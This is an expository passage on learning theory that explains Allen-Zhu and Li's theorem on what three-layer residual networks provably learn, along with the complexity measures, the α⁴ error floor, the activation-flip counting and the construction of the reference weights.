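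Later work also drops the requirement that the kernel stay fixed during training. *Generalization of Scaled Deep ResNets in the Mean-Field Regime* (2024) treats very wide and deep residual networks in the mean-field limit, which describes a network by the probability distribution of its weights instead of by the individual weights. The Gram matrix depends on this distribution, so it changes as the network learns. The proof still relies on a positive smallest eigenvalue, which it has to bound throughout training, and on a limit to how far the distribution moves from its random start. The paper measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and bounds the generalisation gap by a Rademacher complexity.

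## The three-layer residual network: what it provably learns

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a residual network with two trained layers can learn a function built in two stages, and that the number of training examples required depends mainly on the first stage. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, apart from conditions on the length of certain vectors. Its main weakness is a small error that remains however many training examples are used.

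### The network

For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ with $k$ coordinates, the network computes

$$\mathrm{out}_1(x) = A\,\sigma\big((W^{(0)}+W)(x,1)\big),$$
$$\mathrm{out}(x) = \mathrm{out}_1(x) + A\,\sigma\big((V^{(0)}+V)(\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, and $(x,1)$ is the input with an extra coordinate equal to 1, so the last column of each weight matrix adds a constant bias to each neuron's input. The first line is an ordinary two-layer network, in which $m$ neurons take the input and the $k\times m$ matrix $A$ combines their outputs into $k$ numbers. In the second line, another $m$ neurons take those $k$ numbers, the same matrix $A$ combines their outputs, and the skip connection adds the result to $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$.

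The second layer receives only $k$ numbers and a constant, not $x$ itself. When $k=2$, it works with two numbers and the constant, even if $x$ has a thousand coordinates. This bottleneck is the main reason the network can learn from few examples.

The entries of $A$ are drawn at random with variance $1/m$ and stay fixed, while SGD trains only the increments $W$ and $V$. The theorem extends to training $A$ as well, but Allen-Zhu and Li consider the version with fixed $A$ more meaningful. With badly chosen settings, training all the layers can amount to training only the last layer, which is a kernel method.

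### The target

The target functions have the form

$$H(x) = F(x) + \alpha\, G(F(x)),$$

where $H$ now stands for the target and no longer for the number of layers. The base signal $F$ turns the $d$ input coordinates into $k$ numbers. The composite signal $\alpha G(F(x))$ applies a second function $G$ to those $k$ numbers and scales the result by a small factor $\alpha > 0$. Coordinate $r$ of each function is a sum of simple pieces:

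$$F_r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p_F} a_{r,i}\,\phi_{r,i}(\langle w_{r,i}, x\rangle), \qquad G_r(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{p_G} b_{r,i}\,\psi_{r,i}(\langle v_{r,i}, h\rangle).$$

The functions $\phi_{r,i}$ and $\psi_{r,i}$ are smooth functions of a single number, the coefficients $a_{r,i}$ and $b_{r,i}$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the vectors $w_{r,i}$ and $v_{r,i}$ have length $1/\sqrt2$. So $F$ and $G$ are two-layer networks, with $p_F$ and $p_G$ neurons per output. The basic version of the theorem assumes that $x$ and $F(x)$ have length 1. A more general version requires only an upper bound on the length of $F(x)$, but its final error grows with that bound.

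Allen-Zhu and Li offer an analogy with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Kernel methods classify about 85% of its test images correctly, and residual networks about 96%. The base signal would correspond to the 85%, and the composite signal to the additional 11 percentage points. They do not show that the labels of real photographs have this form.

The learning is improper because the trained ReLU network is not a member of the target class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prefer the name "representation independent learning". The trained network produces nearly the same outputs as $H$, but a user cannot read the vectors $w_{r,i}$ off its weights.

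### Two measures of complexity

Some smooth functions are harder to learn than others. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, introduced two ways to measure this, and the residual-network theorem uses them with a small change. Write a function as a power series, $\phi(z) = \sum_i c_i z^i$. Then

$$C_s(\phi) = C^*\sum_{i\ge0} (i+1)\,|c_i|, \qquad C_\varepsilon(\phi) = \sum_{i\ge0}\left((C^*)^i + \Big(C^*\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{i}}\Big)^{i}\right)|c_i|,$$

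where $C^*$ is a large constant, for example $10^4$. The measure $C_s$ governs how many examples the network needs, and $C_\varepsilon$ governs how wide it has to be to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. For a function with several pieces, such as $F$, each measure takes the largest value among the pieces.

For a polynomial of fixed degree with moderate coefficients, both sums are finite and $C_s$ is a constant. For $\sin z = z - z^3/6 + z^5/120 - \dots$, the sum in $C_s$ is

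$$2 + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{6}{120} + \dots = e \approx 2.72.$$

The sum is much larger for functions that oscillate faster. For $\sin(10z)$, each coefficient $c_i$ gains a factor of $10^i$, and the sum rises to about 121,000. The coefficients grow in the same way when the vectors $w_{r,i}$ are longer than the definition allows, because the extra length has to be moved into the function $\phi$.

The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, shows why there are two measures, because learning it takes few examples but a wide network. The sigmoid's coefficients shrink roughly like $\pi^{-i}$, which is fast enough to keep the sum in $C_s$ at about 1.1. But $C_\varepsilon$ multiplies them by $(10^4)^i$, so the full sum diverges. Cutting off the sigmoid's series after a number of terms proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ changes its value by less than $\varepsilon$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and makes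 $C_\varepsilon$ at most a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no power series there. The theorem therefore does not cover ReLU targets, even though the network consists of ReLU neurons. Smooth functions can approximate ReLU to within $\varepsilon$, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues give only approximations with $C_\varepsilon = 2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. They list a better bound for ReLU targets as an open problem.

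The constants are too large for the theorem to give usable widths, so it is informative only about how the requirements scale. With $C^* = 10^4$, $C_\varepsilon$ for the sine has more than 4,000 digits, and the required width is a polynomial in such numbers.

### The guarantee

Let $H$ be the best function in the target class, with population risk OPT. Abbreviate

$$K = k\,p_G\,C_s(G),$$

and suppose that $\alpha$ is at most about $1/K$, so that the composite signal is smaller than the base signal. Choose a risk $\delta \le 1$ to aim for, subject to

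$$\delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{OPT} + \tilde\Theta(\alpha^4K^4).$$

The tilde means that the expression leaves out constants and powers of $\log m$. If the width $m$ is larger than some polynomial in $C_\alpha(F)$, $C_\alpha(G)$, $p_F$ and $1/\alpha$, then SGD with

$$T = \tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{(k\,p_F\,C_s(F))^2}{\delta^2}\right)$$

steps satisfies, with high probability,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|H(x)-\mathrm{out}_t(x)\|^2 \le O(\delta),$$

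where $\mathrm{out}_t$ is the network after $t$ steps. As before, $T$ is also the number of examples. The bound is on the average over the whole run. A network taken from a randomly chosen step is good on average, but the theorem does not single out the last one.

Halving $\delta$ takes four times as many examples. The width affects $T$ only through logarithms, so a network with far more weights than examples does not overfit here. The complexity of $G$ also affects $T$ only through logarithms, but it affects the width and the smallest $\delta$ that the theorem allows.

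The two layers need different step sizes. The step size for $W$ is of order $\delta$, and the one for $V$ is smaller by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{\alpha\,p_G\,C_s(G)}{p_F\,C_s(F)}\right)^2.$$

The second layer only has to produce a correction of order $\alpha$, so its weights need to travel much less far.

The result falls short of the textbook definition of agnostic learning in two ways. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David require the learner to reach a risk of $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, given enough examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's network reaches a risk of a constant multiple of OPT, plus a term of order $\alpha^4$ that does not shrink with more data.

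### Why an error of order α⁴ remains

Suppose the labels are noiseless, and the network learns $F$ perfectly but nothing about the composite signal. Its squared error is then $\alpha^2\|G(F(x))\|^2$, which is of order $\alpha^2$. An error of order $\alpha^4$ is much smaller when $\alpha$ is small, so a network that achieves it must have learned most of the composite signal as well.

The remaining error comes from the input to the second layer. The proof compares the trained network with reference weights, for which the first layer contributes approximately $F(x)$. The second layer should contribute $\alpha G(F(x))$, but it has no access to $F(x)$, only to the trained first layer's output. The reference therefore produces roughly

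$$F(x) + \alpha\,G(\mathrm{out}_1(x)).$$

Even when the full output is close to $H(x)$, $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ can differ from $F(x)$ by order $\alpha$, because the second layer adds a correction of that size. Since $G$ is smooth, its value also changes by order $\alpha$. Multiplying by the factor $\alpha$ in front of $G$ gives an error of order $\alpha^2$, so the squared error is of order $\alpha^4$.

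In a numerical example that ignores the length conditions, $\alpha = 0.1$, $G(z) = z^2$ and $F(x) = 0.6$ for some input $x$. The target value is $0.6 + 0.1\cdot0.36 = 0.636$, so a network that has learned only $F$ has an error of 0.036. If the first layer outputs 0.65 instead of 0.6, the reference gives $0.6 + 0.1\cdot0.4225 \approx 0.642$, an error of about 0.006. More training examples bring the trained network's error closer to the reference's error, but do not reduce the reference's error.

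The proof also gives no reason for the first layer's own error to disappear, because the labels determine only the sum of the two layers' contributions. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the first layer might learn $F + \alpha R$ for some bounded function $R$, while the second layer compensates by learning $\alpha(G(F) - R)$. The sum is then still $F + \alpha G(F)$, although neither layer has learned its own part correctly.

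The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it does not rule out a smaller error. *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) later removed the error floor for a related family of networks.

The short form "$\alpha^4$" omits the factor $K^4$, which limits the result. If $G(F(x))$ has length about 1, the bound $\alpha^4K^4$ improves on the error from learning $F$ alone only when $\alpha$ is below $1/K^2$. The theorem allows $\alpha$ up to about $1/K$, but between these two values it does not show that the network learns the composite signal. If $C^*=10^4$ is taken literally and $G$ has coefficients of order 1, $K$ is at least about 10,000, so $\alpha$ would have to be below $10^{-8}$.

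### About d examples instead of d¹⁰

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the gain with a target whose first stage is linear. The inputs are Gaussian with length about 1, and

$$F(x) = (\langle w_1,x\rangle,\ \langle w_2,x\rangle), \qquad \|w_1\| = \|w_2\| = \sqrt d,$$

while $G$ is a polynomial of degree 10 with constant coefficients. A random input of length 1 has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ in any given direction, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ need length $\sqrt d$ to give outputs of order 1. The definition of the target class requires vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, which moves a factor of $\sqrt{2d}$ into the function $\phi$. So $\phi(z) = \sqrt{2d}\,z$, and $C_s(F)$ is of order $\sqrt d$. The number of examples is then of order

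$$\frac{C_s(F)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{d}{\delta^2}.$$

Earlier bounds on the number of training examples depend on the complexity of the composed function. A term such as $\langle w_1,x\rangle^{10}$ contains the factor $\sqrt d$ ten times, so its complexity is of order $d^5$, and squaring this gives $d^{10}$ examples. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, both the three-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and the kernel-based method in *$\ell_1$-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015) need this many examples. The requirement holds for any accuracy good enough to capture the composite signal.

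"About $d$ examples" treats $\alpha$ as a constant. To reach a risk of order $\alpha^4$, the network needs about $d/\alpha^8$ examples. For $d = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and ignoring all other constants, that is $10^{11}$, compared with $10^{30}$ under the earlier bounds. A learner that knew in advance that the target was

$$H(x) = \langle w_1,x\rangle^{10} - \langle w_2,x\rangle^{10}$$

could use matrix sensing, a specialised technique for recovering hidden directions, with about $d^5 = 10^{15}$ examples.

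Counting coefficients makes the difference plausible. A general polynomial of degree 10 in 1,000 variables has about $3\times10^{23}$ coefficients, too many for any realistic data set to determine, while one in two variables has 66. Once the first layer has found approximately the right two numbers, the second layer only has to learn the polynomial in two variables. The skip connection helps the first layer find those numbers, because $F(x)$ appears directly in the label and is larger than the composite signal.

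The earlier three-layer theorem guarantees a risk of $(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon_0$ for arbitrarily small positive $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_0$, so unlike the residual network's guarantee, it has no floor. But it requires more examples, and its training method needs added noise, gradual shrinking of the weights and an explicit penalty on their size, whereas the residual network uses plain SGD.

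All of these figures are upper bounds. For kernel methods, Allen-Zhu and Li prove a separate lower bound.

### Why both layers train at the same time

The examples contain only $x$ and the combined label, not $F(x)$ separately, so SGD has to separate the two signals and assign each to the right layer. The lower layer learns an approximation of the simpler signal, which the higher layer uses to learn the more complicated one. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process forward feature learning.

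Allen-Zhu and Li argue that their result cannot be obtained by training the first layer alone, freezing it and then training the second. Training the first layer alone fits it to all of $H$, including the composite signal, which it cannot represent efficiently, and may leave it with an error of order $\alpha$. The second layer then receives only this inaccurate version of $F(x)$.

Such an error can be impossible to repair. Suppose the frozen first layer outputs 0.65 for two different inputs whose target values are 0.60 and 0.70. The final output depends on the input only through $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$, so it is the same for both inputs and must miss at least one target by 0.05 or more. If training still updates $W$, the first layer can learn to give the two inputs different outputs.

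Allen-Zhu and Li present this as an explanation and do not prove that layer-by-layer training must fail. They write that repairing the error could be "really hard, or perhaps impossible". Training one layer at a time does work for some other two-stage targets. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions about the target, that a three-layer network trained this way recovers the stages in order. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) also fits the layers one after another, for Gaussian inputs. Its argument that three layers need fewer examples than two relies on an unproved conjecture, and it calls the reason for depth's computational advantage a central open question.

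## The three-layer proof, first half: activation patterns and reference weights

The three-layer proof requires reference weights that are near the random start and stay good as training changes the network. Allen-Zhu and Li use the fact that small increments $W$ and $V$ switch very few neurons on or off. For a fixed activation pattern, a layer's output is linear in its own weights, which makes good reference weights easy to construct. In the first half of the proof, they count the neurons that switch, construct reference weights for the initial pattern, and check that these weights still work for the trained one.

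### The coupling lemma

Write $\tilde x = (x,1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$ because $x$ has length 1. Let $D_1^{(0)}$ be the first layer's activation pattern under the initial weights $W^{(0)}$, and $D_1$ its pattern under $W^{(0)}+W$, so that

$$\mathrm{out}_1(x) = A\,D_1\,(W^{(0)}+W)\,\tilde x.$$

The second layer receives $z = (\mathrm{out}_1(x),1)$. Let $D_2^{(0)}$ and $D_2$ be the activation patterns that $V^{(0)}$ and $V^{(0)}+V$ produce on this $z$. Both use the trained first layer's output, so any difference between them comes from $V$.

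The coupling lemma concerns one fixed input $x$. With high probability over the random start, the following bounds hold for all increments with $\|W\|_2 \le \tau_w$ and $\|V\|_2 \le \tau_v$:

- At most $O\big((\tau_w/\sigma_w)^{2/3}m^{2/3}\big)$ first-layer neurons differ between $D_1^{(0)}$ and $D_1$.
- At most $O\big((\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{2/3}m\big)$ second-layer neurons differ between $D_2^{(0)}$ and $D_2$.
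- The initial weights contribute little to the output:

$$\|A D_1 W^{(0)}\tilde x\| \le \tilde O\!\left(\tau_w\Big(\frac{\tau_w}{\sigma_w\sqrt m}\Big)^{1/3}\right), \qquad \|A D_2 V^{(0)} z\| \le \tilde O\!\left(\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3}\right)\|z\|.$$

The lemma also limits the length of $\mathrm{out}_1(x)$ to $O(\tau_w)$. The numbers $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size of the random start, and the theorem allows a wide range for both:

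| Symbol | Meaning | Size | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_w$ | standard deviation of the entries of $W^{(0)}$ | $m^{-0.49}$ to $m^{-0.01}$ | none |
| $\sigma_v$ | $\sqrt m$ times the standard deviation of the entries of $V^{(0)}$ | a power of $\log m$ to $m^{0.365}$ | none |
| $\tau_w$ | norm limit for $W$ | $\tilde\Theta(k\,p_F\,C_s(F))$, at least 1 | between $m^{0.126}\sigma_w$ and $m^{0.124}\sigma_w^{1/4}$ |
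| $\tau_v$ | norm limit for $V$ | $\tilde\Theta(\alpha\,k\,p_G\,C_s(G))$, at most one over a power of $\log m$ | between $\sigma_v(k/m)^{3/8}$ and $\sigma_v$ over a power of $\log m$ |

The words "for all increments" are essential because training computes $W$ from gradients that depend on $W^{(0)}$, so after training we cannot treat $W^{(0)}$ as random and independent of $W$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) faced the same difficulty with deep networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. They could not control how the trained weights depend on the initial weights, so they proved their bounds for every set of nearby weights, including sets that an adversary might choose after seeing the initial weights.

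### Counting the neurons that flip

Both counts in the lemma come from one proposition about a random vector. Let $g$ have $m$ independent entries with mean zero and variance $1/m$. These entries represent the neurons' inputs at initialization. With high probability over $g$, every vector of changes $g'$ with length at most $\delta \le 1$ flips the sign of at most $O(m\,\delta^{2/3})$ entries when added to $g$.

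Neuron $j$ can flip only if its change is at least as large in magnitude as its initial value, $|g'_j| \ge |g_j|$. For the proof, we choose a threshold $\xi$ and count two groups of neurons separately.

Some neurons have initial pre-activations within $\xi$ of zero. The density of a normal variable with variance $1/m$ is at most $0.4\sqrt m$, so each neuron is in this group with probability at most $0.8\,\xi\sqrt m$. A standard concentration bound then limits the group to $O(\xi\,m^{3/2})$ neurons. Suppose they all flip.

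Any other neuron that flips must have moved by more than $\xi$. The squares of all the changes add up to at most $\delta^2$, so there are at most $\delta^2/\xi^2$ such neurons. Together,

$$\text{flips} \;\le\; O\!\left(\xi\,m^{3/2} + \frac{\delta^2}{\xi^2}\right).$$

A larger threshold increases the first term and decreases the second. The two terms are equal when $\xi^3 = \delta^2/m^{3/2}$, that is, $\xi = \delta^{2/3}/\sqrt m$, and each is then $m\,\delta^{2/3}$.

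This argument uses randomness only to count the neurons that start near zero, and that count does not involve $g'$. The other count is plain arithmetic. The result therefore holds for all $g'$ at once.

An adversary could achieve the power $2/3$ by flipping the neurons closest to zero first, since these need the smallest changes. The $j$-th closest starts at a distance of about $j/(0.8\,m^{3/2})$ from zero, so flipping $n$ neurons this way requires a change whose squared length is about $n^3/(1.9\,m^3)$. Setting this equal to $\delta^2$ gives $n \approx 1.2\,m\,\delta^{2/3}$.

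More detailed information about the movement gives a better count. If no neuron moves by more than $\delta/\sqrt m$, only neurons that start within that distance of zero can flip, and on average there are at most $0.8\,m\,\delta$ of these. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this kind of bound for two-layer networks, where they can limit each neuron's movement separately. For plain three-layer networks, they limit the sum of the fourth powers of the neurons' movements, and the same balancing gives the power $4/5$. The penalty in their training method keeps that sum small. The residual-network proof has no penalty, so it controls only the matrix norms, which gives the weaker power $2/3$.

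For the first layer, the initial values $W^{(0)}\tilde x$ have standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma_w$, and the changes $W\tilde x$ have total length at most $\sqrt2\,\tau_w$. Rescaling the initial values to variance $1/m$ gives

$$\delta = \frac{\tau_w}{\sigma_w\sqrt m}, \qquad m\,\delta^{2/3} = (\tau_w/\sigma_w)^{2/3}\,m^{2/3}.$$

For the second layer, the entries of $V^{(0)}$ already contain the factor $1/\sqrt m$, so $\delta = \tau_v/\sigma_v$.

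Allen-Zhu and Li trace the proposition back at least to *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song. For deep networks, the same three researchers prove that a weight change of spectral norm $\omega$ flips at most $O(m\,\omega^{2/3}L)$ neurons in each of $L$ layers. Depth makes that proof harder, because flips in one layer change the input to the next, which can cause more flips there. The residual network has only two trained layers, so this difficulty hardly arises.

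### Why the initial weights nearly cancel

The initial weights are much larger than the increments. With $m = 10^{12}$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\tau_w = 10$, the vector $W^{(0)}\tilde x$ has length about 141,000, while $W\tilde x$ has length at most 14. But the matrix $A$ combines the neurons with random signs, so most of the initial contribution cancels. To bound what remains, split it according to the initial pattern:

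$$A D_1 W^{(0)}\tilde x \;=\; A D_1^{(0)} W^{(0)}\tilde x \;+\; A\,(D_1 - D_1^{(0)})\,W^{(0)}\tilde x .$$

The first term on the right is the output of the untrained first layer. The vector $D_1^{(0)}W^{(0)}\tilde x$ has length about $\sigma_w\sqrt m$ and is independent of $A$, whose entries have variance $1/m$, so each of the $k$ outputs is a random number of size about $\sigma_w$. The whole term therefore has length about $\sqrt k\,\sigma_w$.

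The other term involves only the neurons that flipped. A neuron that flips started closer to zero than it moved, so the vector $(D_1 - D_1^{(0)})W^{(0)}\tilde x$ is no longer than $W\tilde x$, and its length is at most $\sqrt2\,\tau_w$. It also has few non-zero entries. If $s$ neurons flipped, multiplying by $A$ shrinks it by a further factor of about $\sqrt{s/m}$:

$$\|A y\| \le \tilde O\big(\sqrt{s/m}\big)\,\|y\| \quad\text{for all vectors } y \text{ with at most } s \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

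This inequality holds because a submatrix of $A$ with only $s$ columns has a small spectral norm, and there are few enough such submatrices for the bound to hold for all of them simultaneously. The bound therefore holds even if the adversary chooses which neurons flip after seeing $A$. Substituting the number of flipped neurons for $s$ gives the bound in the lemma, and the square root turns the power $2/3$ into $1/3$.

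The increments do not have to cancel in this way. Training can align $W$ with $A$, and then the only bound on $A D_1 W\tilde x$ is $O(\tau_w)$. In the example, the increments can change the output by about 10, although they are 10,000 times smaller than the initial weights.

The conditions on $\tau_w$ in the table follow from these two terms. The lower limit, $\tau_w \ge m^{0.126}\sigma_w$, makes the flip term larger than the $\sqrt k\,\sigma_w$ term, so the $\sqrt k\,\sigma_w$ term can be left out of the lemma. The upper limit makes the flip term small.

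### What the bound requires of the width

The values $m = 10^{12}$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\tau_w = 10$ lie within the permitted range. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fraction of first-layer neurons that may flip is

$$\frac{s}{m} = \left(\frac{\tau_w}{\sigma_w\sqrt m}\right)^{2/3} = (10^{-4})^{2/3} \approx 0.0022,$$

or about 0.2%. The bound on the leftover contribution is

$$\tau_w\sqrt{s/m} \approx 10\cdot 0.046 = 0.46 .$$

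This leftover is almost half the length of the base signal $F(x)$, which has length 1. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the target error in the theorem is of order $\alpha^2 = 0.01$, so the leftover would have to be nearly fifty times smaller. A trillion neurons are therefore not enough for the proof, even though 99.8% of them keep their initial state.

Widening the network helps slowly. With $\sigma_w$ and $\tau_w$ fixed, the flip term falls like $m^{-1/6}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many neurons. The $\sqrt k\,\sigma_w$ term falls only if $\sigma_w$ does, but a smaller $\sigma_w$ puts more neurons near their switching point. For a small number of outputs, the best compromise is roughly $\sigma_w = \tau_w/m^{1/8}$, which makes both terms about $\tau_w/m^{1/8}$. To bring them down to 0.01 with $\tau_w = 10$, the network needs $m = 10^{24}$ neurons and $\sigma_w = 0.01$, and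 at most one neuron in a million may then flip.

The required width therefore grows with the eighth power of $\tau_w$. Since $\tau_w$ is proportional to the complexity $C_s(F)$, a base signal that is twice as complex needs 256 times the width. The lemma's simplified bound, $O(m^{-0.001})$, covers the whole permitted range but is far weaker. With a hidden constant of 1, it drops below 0.1 only when $m$ exceeds $10^{1000}$.

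The proof needs these widths, but real training may need much smaller ones. The count assumes the changes concentrate on the neurons that are easiest to flip. If training instead spread its changes evenly, fewer than 0.01% of the neurons in the example would flip, each from a starting value very close to zero, and the leftover from flips would be below 0.001. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song attribute most of the large powers in their width requirement to the same kind of worst-case treatment of ReLU, and expect much better bounds for smooth activations.

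### A net over the second layer's inputs

The flip count applies to a fixed input chosen independently of the random weights. The data input $x$ meets this condition, but the second layer's input $z$ does not, because $z$ depends on the trained $W$, and the gradients that produced $W$ depended on $V^{(0)}$. In principle, training could move $z$ to a point where unusually many second-layer neurons are about to switch.

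The proof rules this out by covering every possible $z$. Multiplying $z$ by a positive number does not change which neurons are on, so the proof only needs to consider vectors of length 1. A fine grid of such vectors, called a net, contains a point very close to each of them. The bound on the number of flips has only a tiny probability of failing at each grid point, and the sum of these probabilities limits the chance that it fails anywhere on the grid. Between grid points, $V^{(0)}z$ changes so little that hardly any more neurons can flip.

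For $k=2$ outputs, $z$ has three coordinates, so the vectors of length 1 form an ordinary sphere. With $m = 10^{12}$ and a grid spacing of $1/m$, the net has about $10^{25}$ points. Ignoring constants, the chance of failure at each point is about $e^{-m^{2/3}} = e^{-10^8}$, so the chance of failure at one or more points is still negligible.

This argument depends on the bottleneck between the layers. If the second layer received all $m$ hidden values instead of $k$ numbers, a net with the same spacing would need more than $e^m$ points, and a failure probability of $e^{-m^{2/3}}$ per point would be much too large.

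The fraction of second-layer neurons that may flip, $(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{2/3}$, does not fall as the network gets wider unless $\sigma_v$ grows. The initial weights $V^{(0)}$ therefore have to be large compared with the norm limit. For $\tau_v = 0.1$ and $\sigma_v = 100$, about 1% of the neurons may flip, and the leftover is at most

$$\tau_v(\tau_v/\sigma_v)^{1/3} = 0.1\cdot0.1 = 0.01$$

per unit length of $z$. This equals $\tau_v^2$. In general, the leftover is at most $\tau_v^2$ whenever $\sigma_v \ge 1/\tau_v^2$. Since $\tau_v$ is proportional to $\alpha$, that is of order $\alpha^2$, like the error that the theorem already allows.

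The effect of flipped neurons on the output also depends on the scale of the output weights. In the plain three-layer network of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, up to $m^{0.999}$ neurons of the second hidden layer can flip, and the output weights are $\sqrt m$ times larger than in the residual network. They note that the flips can change the output by as much as $m^{0.499}$, so restoring the initial activation pattern after training would make the output meaningless. Their proof therefore has to deal with the changed pattern directly.

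### Building a smooth function from neurons that switch on and off

The other task is to find weights that represent the target. Allen-Zhu and colleagues introduced the main tool, which they call "indicator to function", and the residual-network proof uses a modified version. The tool shows that random neurons, each contributing a fixed number when on and nothing when off, can reproduce a smooth function on average.

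Let $x$ and $u$ be vectors of length 1, and let $c = \langle u,x\rangle$. The goal is to produce $\phi(c)$ for some smooth function $\phi$. Draw a random vector $g$ with independent standard normal entries, and let the neuron be on when $\langle g,x\rangle \ge 0$. Give it the weight $h(\langle g,u\rangle)$, where $h$ is a function of our choice. The weight may depend on the neuron's own direction $g$ and on the target's direction $u$, but not on the input. The average output is

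$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{\langle g,x\rangle\ge0\}\;h(\langle g,u\rangle)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Take the linear target $\phi(c) = c$. Split $\langle g,u\rangle$ into a part along $x$ and an independent remainder:

$$\langle g,u\rangle = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;s', \qquad s = \langle g,x\rangle,$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are independent standard normal variables. Whether the neuron is on depends only on $s$, so the part with $s'$ averages to zero, and

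$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{s\ge0\}\,\langle g,u\rangle\big] = c\;\mathbb{E}\big[s\,\mathbf 1\{s\ge0\}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The choice $h(t) = \sqrt{2\pi}\,t \approx 2.51\,t$ therefore gives exactly $c$. The neurons that are on for $x$ tend to point towards $x$, so if $c = 0.3$, the average of $\langle g,u\rangle$ over these neurons is about 0.24. Half of all neurons are on, so the average over all neurons, counting the others as zero, is about 0.12. Multiplying by 2.51 recovers 0.3.

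Higher odd powers need other functions. For $c^3$, the proof uses $h(t) = -\sqrt{2\pi}\,(t^3-3t)$, where $t^3-3t$ is the third Hermite polynomial. The Hermite polynomial of odd degree $i$ produces only a multiple of $c^i$, so the proof can reproduce a power series for $\phi$ term by term. It caps each polynomial at large $|t|$ to keep $h$ bounded, which adds an error below $\varepsilon$.

The two complexity measures bound the resulting function $h$, whose largest value is at most $C_\varepsilon(\phi)$ and whose mean square is at most $C_s(\phi)^2$. The largest value determines how many random neurons it takes for the sum to be close to its average, and the mean square determines the Frobenius norm of the reference weights.

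Even powers such as $c^2$ do not work directly. Apart from ties, every neuron is on for exactly one of $x$ and $-x$, so the average outputs for $x$ and $-x$ add up to the constant $\mathbb{E}[h]$. The method can therefore produce only a constant plus an odd function. In the original version, each neuron has a separate random bias, which breaks this symmetry and allows all powers. The residual-network version treats the bias as part of the weight vector and has to handle even powers differently. It writes

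$$\phi(z) = \phi_+(z) + z\,\phi_-(z),$$

where $\phi_+$ contains the constant and odd terms and $\phi_-$ contains only odd terms. For $z^2$, the random neurons supply one factor of $z$, and the increments supply the other because the network multiplies them by the input.

### The reference weights and their norms

In the network, the input is $\tilde x$ and the random directions are the rows $w_j^{(0)}$ of $W^{(0)}$. After the rewriting for even powers, each piece of the target has the form

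$$a\,\phi\big(\langle u,\tilde x\rangle/\sqrt2\big)\,\langle q,\tilde x\rangle,$$

where $u$ and $q$ have length 1 and $|a|\le1$. For a single piece and a single output, the reference increment for neuron $j$ is

$$w_j^* = A_{1j}\; a\; h\!\left(\frac{\langle w_j^{(0)},u\rangle}{\sigma_w}\right) q .$$

With the initial pattern, these increments contribute

$$A D_1^{(0)}W^*\tilde x = \sum_{j=1}^m A_{1j}^2\;\mathbf 1\{\langle w_j^{(0)},\tilde x\rangle\ge0\}\;a\,h\!\left(\frac{\langle w_j^{(0)},u\rangle}{\sigma_w}\right)\langle q,\tilde x\rangle .$$

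The entry $A_{1j}$ appears once in the reference weight and once in the output layer, so each term of the sum contains its square, which is positive and has mean $1/m$. The sum is therefore close to the average from the previous section and reproduces the piece of the target. The initial weights do not contain the factor $A_{1j}$, so their contributions cancel.

If the target has several pieces, their reference increments add. The same neurons can also serve several outputs. The increment for another output $r'$ then enters output $r$ with the factor $A_{rj}A_{r'j}$, which has mean zero, so the interference averages out.

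For the linear target $F(x) = \langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\| = 1/\sqrt2$, the construction uses $u = (\sqrt2\,w,0)$, $h(t) = \sqrt{2\pi}\,t$ and $q = (0,\dots,0,1)$. Because $q$ points along the extra coordinate of $\tilde x$, the reference increments change only the biases, yet the network still represents a linear function of $x$. The squared Frobenius norm of $W^*$ is about $2\pi$, so the norm is about 2.5 at any width, and a single neuron's increment is typically about $2.5/\sqrt m$.

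The random sum for this target differs from its average by about $3/\sqrt m$. Reducing this error to 0.01 takes about 100,000 neurons, compared with $10^{24}$ for the flip bound with $\tau_w = 10$. So for simple targets, good weights exist at moderate widths, and the proof needs the much larger width to keep the activation pattern stable.

In general, the construction satisfies

$$\|W^*\|_F \le \frac{\tau_w}{10}, \qquad \|V^*\|_F \le \frac{\tau_v}{10}.$$

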